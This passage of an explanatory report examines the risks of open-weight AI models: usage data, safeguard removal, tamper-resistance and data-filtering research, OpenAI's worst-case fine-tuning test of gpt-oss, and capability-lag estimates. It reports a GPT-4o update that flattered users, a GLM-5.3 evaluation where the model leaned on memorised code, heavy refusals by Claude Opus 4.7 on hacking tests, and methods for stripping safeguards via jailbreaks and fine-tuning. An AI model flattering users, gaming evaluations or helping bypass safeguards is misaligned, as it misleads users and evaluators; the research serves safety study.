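When a model's weights are openly available, the developer's ability to withdraw it is the hardest power to replace. In 2025, after an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version on its own servers, and users did not have to do anything. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a repaired version and ask Hugging Face to remove the old one, and most new users would then get the repaired version. But there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

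Casper and colleagues do not report any such fault in gpt-oss, so the comparison is about what OpenAI can do to fix each model, not which one did more harm. OpenAI's control over GPT-4o also caused part of the problem, since it let the company give millions of people a worse model without asking them. OpenAI cannot change the personality of a copy of gpt-oss that someone runs on their own machine.

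Permanence matters most for dangers that nobody knows about at release. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that someone discovers a dangerous new use for a particular model. If a company sells access to the model for two years and then retires it, the chance of such a discovery while the model is in service is 2%, and the company can respond if it happens. If the weights are public and people keep copies for ten years, the chance is nearly 10%, and the company can only issue a warning. However, a ten-year-old model may be so far behind newer ones that its dangers hardly matter.

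A developer can at least delay releasing a model's weights, a step it cannot reverse. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 but, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, did not upload the full weights until July 27. During those eleven days, it could still have decided to withhold them. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged releases like this, which let a developer watch for unexpected uses before it releases the weights. Eleven days is enough to notice that a model encourages self-harm, but probably not enough to notice misuse that takes months to prepare.

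### How many people use open-weight models

Nobody knows how many people can use an open model, though there are several partial counts. The simplest is downloads. According to "Economies of Open Intelligence", a preprint on Hugging Face cited in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, Chinese developers account for 2.7 billion downloads, or 44% of the total, and American ones for 1.7 billion. The total is therefore about 6 billion, or roughly three downloads for every four people on Earth. The number of people who have installed a language model is obviously smaller, and much of the difference probably comes from software that downloads the same model again whenever a new server starts. Download counts are more useful for comparing open models with one another than for estimating how many people use them.

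Another measure comes from gateways, companies that pass their customers' requests on to many models. They count tokens, the short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes. OpenRouter, an American gateway, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, reports in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that open-weight models account for about 60% of the gateway's tokens but only 26% of the spending. These figures imply that the average token from a closed model costs about four times as much as one from an open-weight model.

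The trend is the same at Vercel, another gateway. Open-weight models handled 56% of its tokens in August 2026, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). Their share rose from 7% at the end of 2025 to over 71% in September 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

These are shares of tokens, not users. A programmer's software agent might use 50 million tokens overnight, while someone who asks a chatbot ten short questions a day might use 5,000. The agent would then count as much as 10,000 such people. Walker reports that agents overtook humans as the main source of OpenRouter's tokens in February 2026. Customers may also send long, routine jobs to open models because they are cheap, which would raise open models' share of tokens without adding users.

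Gateway data are also incomplete, since OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* cover only requests that pass through its own service. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports the House committees' warning that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese open-weight models, because companies can run those models on their own machines. The data do miss that use, but they also leave out an enormous amount of closed-model use, because people who open ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from Anthropic do not go through OpenRouter. These two omissions may not cancel out, so the true share of open-weight models could be higher or lower than 60%.

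### What the House committees found

The committees got more direct evidence of actual use from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They requested documents, held briefings and reviewed the companies' written answers over seven months.

Airbnb told US lawmakers that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Many of these guests and hosts have probably never heard of Qwen.

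According to IANS, DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese companies. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had each cost it at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash said it could switch away from most of them almost immediately, but replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer. IANS notes that spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

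Use is even harder to trace when someone builds a new model from an old one. The House Homeland Security Committee says a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, on a Moonshot model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Governments can lose track of their own use too. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that a US government website used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations.

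The three companies are not a representative sample, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". The committees also wanted to warn against Chinese technology, so they had a reason to stress how far it has spread. But the figures come from the companies, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate. They show that open-weight models can reach a very large number of people through ordinary products. Neither these figures nor any other count I know of shows that open-weight models reach more people than closed ones.

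The Airbnb case also shows that another company may still be able to control how a model is used when its developer cannot. Alibaba cannot read the conversations or cut them off, but Airbnb can do both, and American regulators can easily locate Airbnb. According to IANS, the committees accept that customers' data is much less likely to go straight to China when a model runs on American servers. A customer who distrusts the developer benefits from the developer's lack of control. Uren reports that DoorDash told the committees it treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping guardrails. Such precautions protect against a faulty model, but not against a user who has their own copy and wants to do harm.

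### Hosts, very large models and leaks

Much open-weight use goes through companies that host the models, so to the customer it looks like using a closed model. Walker reports that US-headquartered providers serve 44% of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers run on Chinese-built models. These hosts can check identities, read requests and close accounts just as OpenAI can, so regulators who want to limit misuse can approach them.

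But a customer whom one host refuses can try another. Walker counts 1,342 combinations of a model and a provider on OpenRouter, up from about 330 at the start of 2026. Suppose ten hosts offer the same model and each catches 90% of the misusers who apply. If the hosts decide independently, a misuser who tries all ten has a 65% chance of getting past at least one (1 minus 0.9 to the power 10). A single closed developer with the same catch rate would let only 10% through. The ten hosts could narrow the gap by sharing lists of banned customers, but a banned customer could still download the weights.

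Even people who have a model's weights may be unable to run it because of its size. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each weight needs one byte. A good laptop has perhaps 32 gigabytes of memory, and it would take thirteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each just to hold the model. Anyone may download such a model, but few people can run it at home. Most would have to rent machines from a cloud company, which can check their identity but usually does not look at what they run. This barrier is more likely to stop an amateur with little money than a government or a rich criminal gang.

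The barrier also falls over time, while the weights stay public. Users can store each weight less precisely, which might halve the memory they need, with some loss of quality. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese developers as prioritizing efficient models that are easy to deploy in different settings. QOSHE's *China's AI Heist* (2026) reports that AI systems are rapidly moving from data centres to laptops and phones, where they work without a remote server. Controls on chips and cloud services may therefore be useful for the largest models for a few years. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

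A leak can end a developer's control over who uses its model. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them on the internet forum 4chan. Meta could not recall them after that, just as OpenAI cannot recall the weights of gpt-oss, which it released openly. Someone who steals a closed model's weights might instead keep them secret. The thief would then be the only user the developer could not refuse or monitor, and its customers would still face every check. Such thefts are part of the argument that closed models pose the larger risk.

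A leaked model would probably spread differently from one that its developer published. A company like Airbnb probably wouldn't build its customer service on stolen weights, and a reputable host probably wouldn't offer them. Criminals and hostile governments would not be deterred by the theft. A leak could therefore give the model to the people most likely to misuse it, while most of the businesses and researchers who benefit from an open release would avoid it.

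## Adaptability: what users can change after release

People who download a model's weights can change the model as well as run it. A hospital can train it on its own records, a software company can specialize it for programming, and a criminal can try to make it help with things its developer trained it to refuse. Companies want open-weight models largely because of this adaptability, but it is also the basis for premise 3 of the argument against them, that adaptable models acquire uses and abilities that no test before release covers.

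### Three kinds of change

The most common reason to change a model is probably to fit it to a task it can already do fairly well. For example, Airbnb customised Qwen to summarise support cases.

Users can also add abilities by training the model further or connecting it to tools such as a web browser. A model that finished training in January can report October's news once it has a browser, even though its weights have not changed.

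Other users remove safeguards so that the model answers requests it used to refuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this takes little expertise or money, and report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release. Some people probably download them just to write a violent novel. But Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

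Users can remove a model's safeguards, which changes which requests it refuses, or they can add to its abilities. The worst case requires both the ability to help with serious harm and missing safeguards. A model that has never learned any virology is not much use to a bioterrorist even if it answers every question, and one that could help but refuses is dangerous only to the extent that people can get past the refusal.

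One round of training can make several of these changes at once, sometimes by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned protected models on ordinary encyclopedia text, and one common type of protection soon stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a model to write better product descriptions could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without noticing, because its customers never ask about pathogens.

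### Why testing the released version is not enough

One of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release in August 2025 asked for long written answers about biological threats. Human experts scored about 20% on it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, the copy beat the experts. Because the first score measured refusals, anyone who saw only that score might have wrongly concluded that the model had nothing dangerous to offer.

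A developer can fix part of this problem by also testing a copy without safeguards. Added abilities are harder to anticipate, because the developer has to guess what data, tools and training methods other people will use, including some not yet invented. Even small changes in how people use a model can affect its performance. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the Chinese model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that its developer, Z.ai, had recommended.

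Such a test can prove that a model is able to design a working cyberattack, but not that it is unable to. If the model doesn't produce one, the testers know only that their own attempts failed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This is true of closed models too, but their developers can test them again whenever they add a tool, and can remove the tool if the result is bad. A developer that publishes weights has to rely on tests it ran before anyone else had changed the model.

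Derivative models still have limits, because further training costs money and needs good data. If people could cheaply turn a weak model into one of the best in the world, companies would already be selling the results. Testing the original model therefore gives a reasonable idea of what someone with a small budget could make from it, but a less reliable idea of what a well-funded company could make.

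### Cursor's Composer 2 and who is responsible for it

In March 2026 Anysphere released Composer 2, the coding model in Cursor, which it built from Moonshot's open-weight general-purpose model Kimi K2.5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained Kimi K2.5 further on programming, first on more text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 3% of them at a time. The company claims that it codes as well as the best models available.

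Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base model (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). If so, Anysphere used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot. Robinson had a reason to stress the company's contribution, because people were criticising it for passing off someone else's model as its own. But even if he exaggerated, any tests Moonshot ran on Kimi K2.5 could not have covered most of the training behind Composer 2.

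According to VentureBeat, an independent developer known as Fynn identified the base model within hours of the launch by finding its name in traffic from Cursor. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits employees of Kimi's developer with the identification, and adds that the commercial licence ran through Fireworks, the company that hosts the model for Cursor.

Suppose Composer 2 writes payroll software with a security hole, and thieves use the hole to steal salaries. Four parties had some chance to prevent this.

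| Party | What it could have done | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Choose better training data and test Kimi K2.5 before release | Supervise what others did to the model later |
| Fireworks | Monitor the service and stop running a faulty model | Repair the model's weights without Anysphere |
| Anysphere | Test Composer 2, retrain it and limit its tools | Change how Moonshot had trained the base model |
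| The payroll company | Have a person review the code | Inspect or change the weights of Composer 2 |

The contracts assign little of this responsibility to Moonshot. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) lets anyone modify and sell the model but provides no warranty. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a post on a consultancy's blog, says that companies must credit the model once a product passes 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. This condition may protect Moonshot's reputation, but it doesn't require anyone to test modified versions.

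An investigator could at least find out where the security hole came from. Kimi K2.5 is public, so anyone with enough computing power could give it and Composer 2 the same programming task 100 times each. If Composer made the mistake 9 times and Kimi 8 times, Anysphere probably inherited the problem, but if Kimi made it only once, Anysphere's own training or tools are the more likely cause. With a derivative of a closed model, the investigator would need the original developer's permission to run this test.

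It seems sensible to expect each party to test for what it can control. Moonshot should find out what an ordinary user could easily make Kimi do, and Anysphere should test whatever it added. This works for a company with an office, customers and a reputation, but not for an anonymous person who removes a model's safeguards, posts the result online and has no intention of testing it. In that case, a regulator can easily reach only the original developer and the site hosting the altered model.

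Casper and colleagues add that when a model passes through a long chain of developers, any of them can introduce a fault, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Researchers are working on ways to trace a model's ancestry from its weights, but checking every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. The methods also work poorly on models made by merging several others. Some developers put hidden watermarks in their models, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning can make the watermarks undetectable.

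### How well safeguards hold

For an assessment published in July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. But it refused none of the ten practical tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks, probably because the tasks, unlike the requests, did not state a bad purpose.

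GLM-5.2 complied with sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. The jailbreaks used in testing often made its answers less detailed, so a malicious user who got past a refusal might still have learned little.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, got a starker result. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that has both harmful and legitimate uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. The two evaluations had similar results on practical hacking tasks but seem to differ on biology, perhaps because the questions were posed differently.

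The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also failed to prevent hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute in which the model did not refuse to develop attacks or use them against a simulated network. It was less capable at this work than the leading American models.

CAISI tested the models' safeguards under different conditions. It used the public versions of the American models, including any filters their developers had placed around them, but ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may have on its service. So the results are better evidence of what a misuser can get from each model than of how carefully each company trains its models. They also understate the risk from GLM-5.2, and CAISI calls them a lower bound, because it did not test a copy with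 its safeguards removed.

People get past the safeguards of closed models too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests, so users do not need to find a new one for each request. People can also use fine-tuning services to weaken a closed model's safeguards.

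xAI and Google can repair their closed models, while Z.ai cannot repair the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have downloaded. This is an advantage for closed models, but it is easy to overstate. If testers report 300 jailbreaks and the developer fixes 99% of them, three still work, and someone misusing the model needs only one. The developer also can't fix jailbreaks it doesn't know about. Its ability to watch for suspicious requests and close accounts probably helps more, because a jailbreak may then work for only a day or a week. The developer of an open model cannot restore safeguards that someone has removed from a private copy.

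### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of training, after it has learned most of what it knows about the world. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. The dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, and a little more training can make it accessible again.

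Some researchers have tried to make deeper changes to how a model processes harmful text. A model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce its reply. In a method called circuit breaking, developers train the model so that harmful text produces activations as unrelated as possible to those it produced before, while the activations for harmless text stay the same. The model then has trouble processing the harmful topic at all.

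This works well against clever prompts but much less well against further training. Casper and colleagues report that developers of such defences often claim they resist training on thousands of examples. When other researchers attack them, even the best fail after several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Defences that last longer tend to make the model generally less knowledgeable and less fluent.

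Developers of popular models rarely report using these methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, and found no mention of training for resistance to tampering. Some developers may have tried it without saying so. Six of the reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, two of them in only one to three sentences.

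### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learns something dangerous, users can't recover that knowledge by removing safeguards added later; they have to teach it to the model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some of the models on all the text and others on a version without material related to biological threats.

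They first used another language model to list key terms from about 24,000 biology documents. A simple program then searched the training text for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of them to raise concern, so the researchers kept those without further checks. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest, about one document in twelve.

Filtering this way removes a lot of harmless biology. In a more selective version, used in the final phase of training, a second program checked whether each suspicious document was really about a dangerous topic. This cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. The second program added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training, so cost is not a good reason for a large developer to skip the filter.

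O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions rather than on real instructions for making weapons. The questions cover related but fairly harmless facts, such as which mutations appeared when a flu virus spread through the air between mammals. Always picking the longest answer would get 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

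In that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then attacked the models in several ways and compared filtering with circuit breaking.

| What the attacker does | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it further on text about biological threats | Resists for 10,000 steps | Gives way more than ten times sooner |
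| Trains it further on unrelated text | Resists | Soon gives way |
| Supplies a text that contains the answer | Answers well | Mostly fails to answer |
| Supplies such a text after further training | Answers well | Answers well |

A model with both protections did better than a model with either one, but even that model failed in the last case.

The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker who can do this can probably afford to continue for longer. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The biology documents and test questions they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would presumably need rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much of this material an attacker would need, so the strength of this barrier is uncertain.

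Filtering also does little if the attacker can give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper for the model could also read it without the model. Their reply is reassuring about facts that are easy to look up and understand, but less so if a model with a browser can find and combine papers that a beginner would not know to look for. A model that has learned no virology might be bad at this too, since human experts search their own field better than beginners do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

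The experiment also used small models that perform worse than even other open models of their size. Larger models learn more from each document, so a filter that misses a few dangerous papers might work for a small model but not a large one.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss gives another reason for caution. The company filtered the training text for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. This is probably because halving the datasets left far too much in. If a fact appears in 1,000 documents, halving the data leaves 500 of them, while a filter that catches 99% leaves ten. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers publish too little about their filters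 for outsiders to check.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Most people who use a language model never ask it how a virus spreads between mammals, so a developer can remove that material and still sell a good programming assistant, translator or tutor. The model will be less useful to some biologists, a few of whom may be working on vaccines, but most customers will lose little.

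Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw needs to understand what an attacker could do with it, and often needs to demonstrate the attack to show that the repair works. Removing everything about software flaws from the training data would probably make a model worse at writing software and less helpful to defenders. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the open questions about filtering.

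In OpenAI's tests, Wallace and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking tasks came from misjudging how long a command would take, using tools clumsily, or giving up on a promising approach too soon. A lack of security knowledge was usually not the cause. A developer that fixes these problems to make a better office assistant also makes the model better at hacking, and there is no set of dangerous documents it could remove from the training data to prevent this.

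O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish precise knowledge from general tendencies. A model learns a specific laboratory fact from a few documents, so removing them from the training data can prevent this. But a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, from almost anywhere in the data. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into toxic output than models trained on unfiltered data. One suggested reason is that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

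One case hints that missing training data can limit hacking ability after all. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weaker at attacks than at other work because Moonshot trained it partly on the outputs of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of such copying. If he is right, Anthropic's safeguards would have accidentally filtered Moonshot's training data. But this explanation is a guess based on a disputed accusation, and Kimi K3 could be weaker at attacks for more ordinary reasons.

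### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise, good data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and did not release them.

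They judged the results by OpenAI's own threshold for "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. They also compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below the threshold.

Making the model comply with harmful requests was easy, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower on OpenAI's other main tests. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

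Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. An attacker can get both without a large store of secret biological data, which suggests that a cheaper attack might achieve much of the same effect.

The training made almost no difference to hacking. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser rarely helped. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. Someone searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably alert its owner.

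OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either area, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then released it, partly because other open models were already about as capable.

The test is good evidence that an attacker using 2025 methods would have struggled to make gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3. OpenAI used some of the best training methods in the industry, which most attackers don't have. It also published enough detail for outsiders to criticise the work. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI relied on its own framework, had no outside oversight, and compared its model with rivals that keep improving. The first two objections seem fair even though SecureBio helped with the tests, because OpenAI alone set the threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it.

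Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their work. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers have got better results by having several copies of a model divide up the work. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and answering questions well is different from succeeding in a laboratory. They also did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

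Wallace and colleagues also did not test an attacker who gives the model extensive further pretraining, as Anysphere says it did with Kimi. They acknowledge that training the model on the biology documents that had been filtered out might have worked better than their own method. The comparison with o4-mini suggests the gain would be small, but they did not test this.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues, who collected their data in October 2025, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting anything comparable. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in 2026, according to The Next Web.

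Even a thorough test becomes less informative over time. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the browsers, software and training methods of 2025, but anyone who kept a copy can use it with those available today.

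## How far open models trail closed ones

In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released in February. By that comparison, open models were four months behind, a delay called the capability lag. Estimates of the lag from 2026 range from about two months to about eight. Premise 4 of the argument, that open-weight models are close enough to the frontier for their risks to matter, depends on how long the lag is.

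### Matching models and counting months

To measure the lag, a tester scores an open model, finds the first closed model that did at least as well, and counts the months between their release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index on which GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The short lag still left a large difference in ability because the best closed models had improved quickly in those months.

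The frontier also moves in jumps, which makes the method sensitive to small differences in score. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 from February 1 and 120 from April 1. An open model released on September 1 with a score of 101 is five months behind, because no closed model did as well before April. With a score of 99, it would be seven months behind. A two-point difference, which may be chance, therefore changes the lag by two months. Matching each open model to the closed model with the nearest score would put both seven months behind.

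Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index to reduce the effect of luck. It found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the best open model available and identified the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The average therefore includes the wait between releases. An open model that is four months behind at release will be six months behind two months later if no better open model has come out.

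Epoch's standard for "not clearly better" favors open models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi could count as having caught up with Gemini. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

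Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on raising scores on public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their most capable models, and an index can only include models that people have tested.

### One model, four estimates

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model matched closed models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking, and its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* fall between these two estimates.

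| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, attack on a simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI's method comes from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model's estimated chance of solving a task depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which came out in the same week, scored 1,260. So GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek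 would solve half the time.

DeepSeek's own estimate was so much lower mainly because it used different tests. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91% on a public set of science questions, but they scored 44% and 60% on a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. Nobody could have trained on the private test, and CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results. The mathematics tests were too easy to separate the models, since V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored between 92% and 100%.

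Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private programming test. In CAISI's assessment, the model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. That put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

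Hacking tests that use public code can also be easier than they look. The security firm Irregular asked Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, to find flaws planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, though sometimes the code only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so the problem makes scores less reliable without necessarily favouring open models.

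### Hacking ability from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3

AISI reported in July 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The two ends of the newer range come mostly from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this test as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

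AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It is also unclear whether a model that stops at step 11 knows too little about hacking or loses track of a long plan. When AISI used a larger set of short tasks and raised the limit on each from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, each open model still matched the same closed ones. But AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Attackers can also combine models. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, found V4 Pro weaker on its own than the older GLM-5.1, but argues that the two are more capable together because they approach problems differently.

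AISI's estimate is of little use for predicting how long open models would take to match the closed models of April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Testers can measure the lag behind such a model only after an open model matches it.

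Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build an attack from a known flaw in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. Those models gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models.

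Kimi K3 did, however, complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who can try again may care more about that one success than about the average. If the true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The true rate is very uncertain after only ten attempts, and could be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network had no defenders or penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated attempts would be riskier on a real one.

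The two institutes switched off the filters around the American models to measure their abilities, but a criminal who uses the public versions faces those filters. The lag therefore compares abilities, and an open model that is months behind might still give a criminal more practical help than a better closed one.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* points to a smaller gap. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored 0% on Irregular's long attack scenarios. Closed models began to complete some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so in July, which suggests a lag of roughly half a year on this test.

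### GLM-5.3 and the tests of autumn 2026

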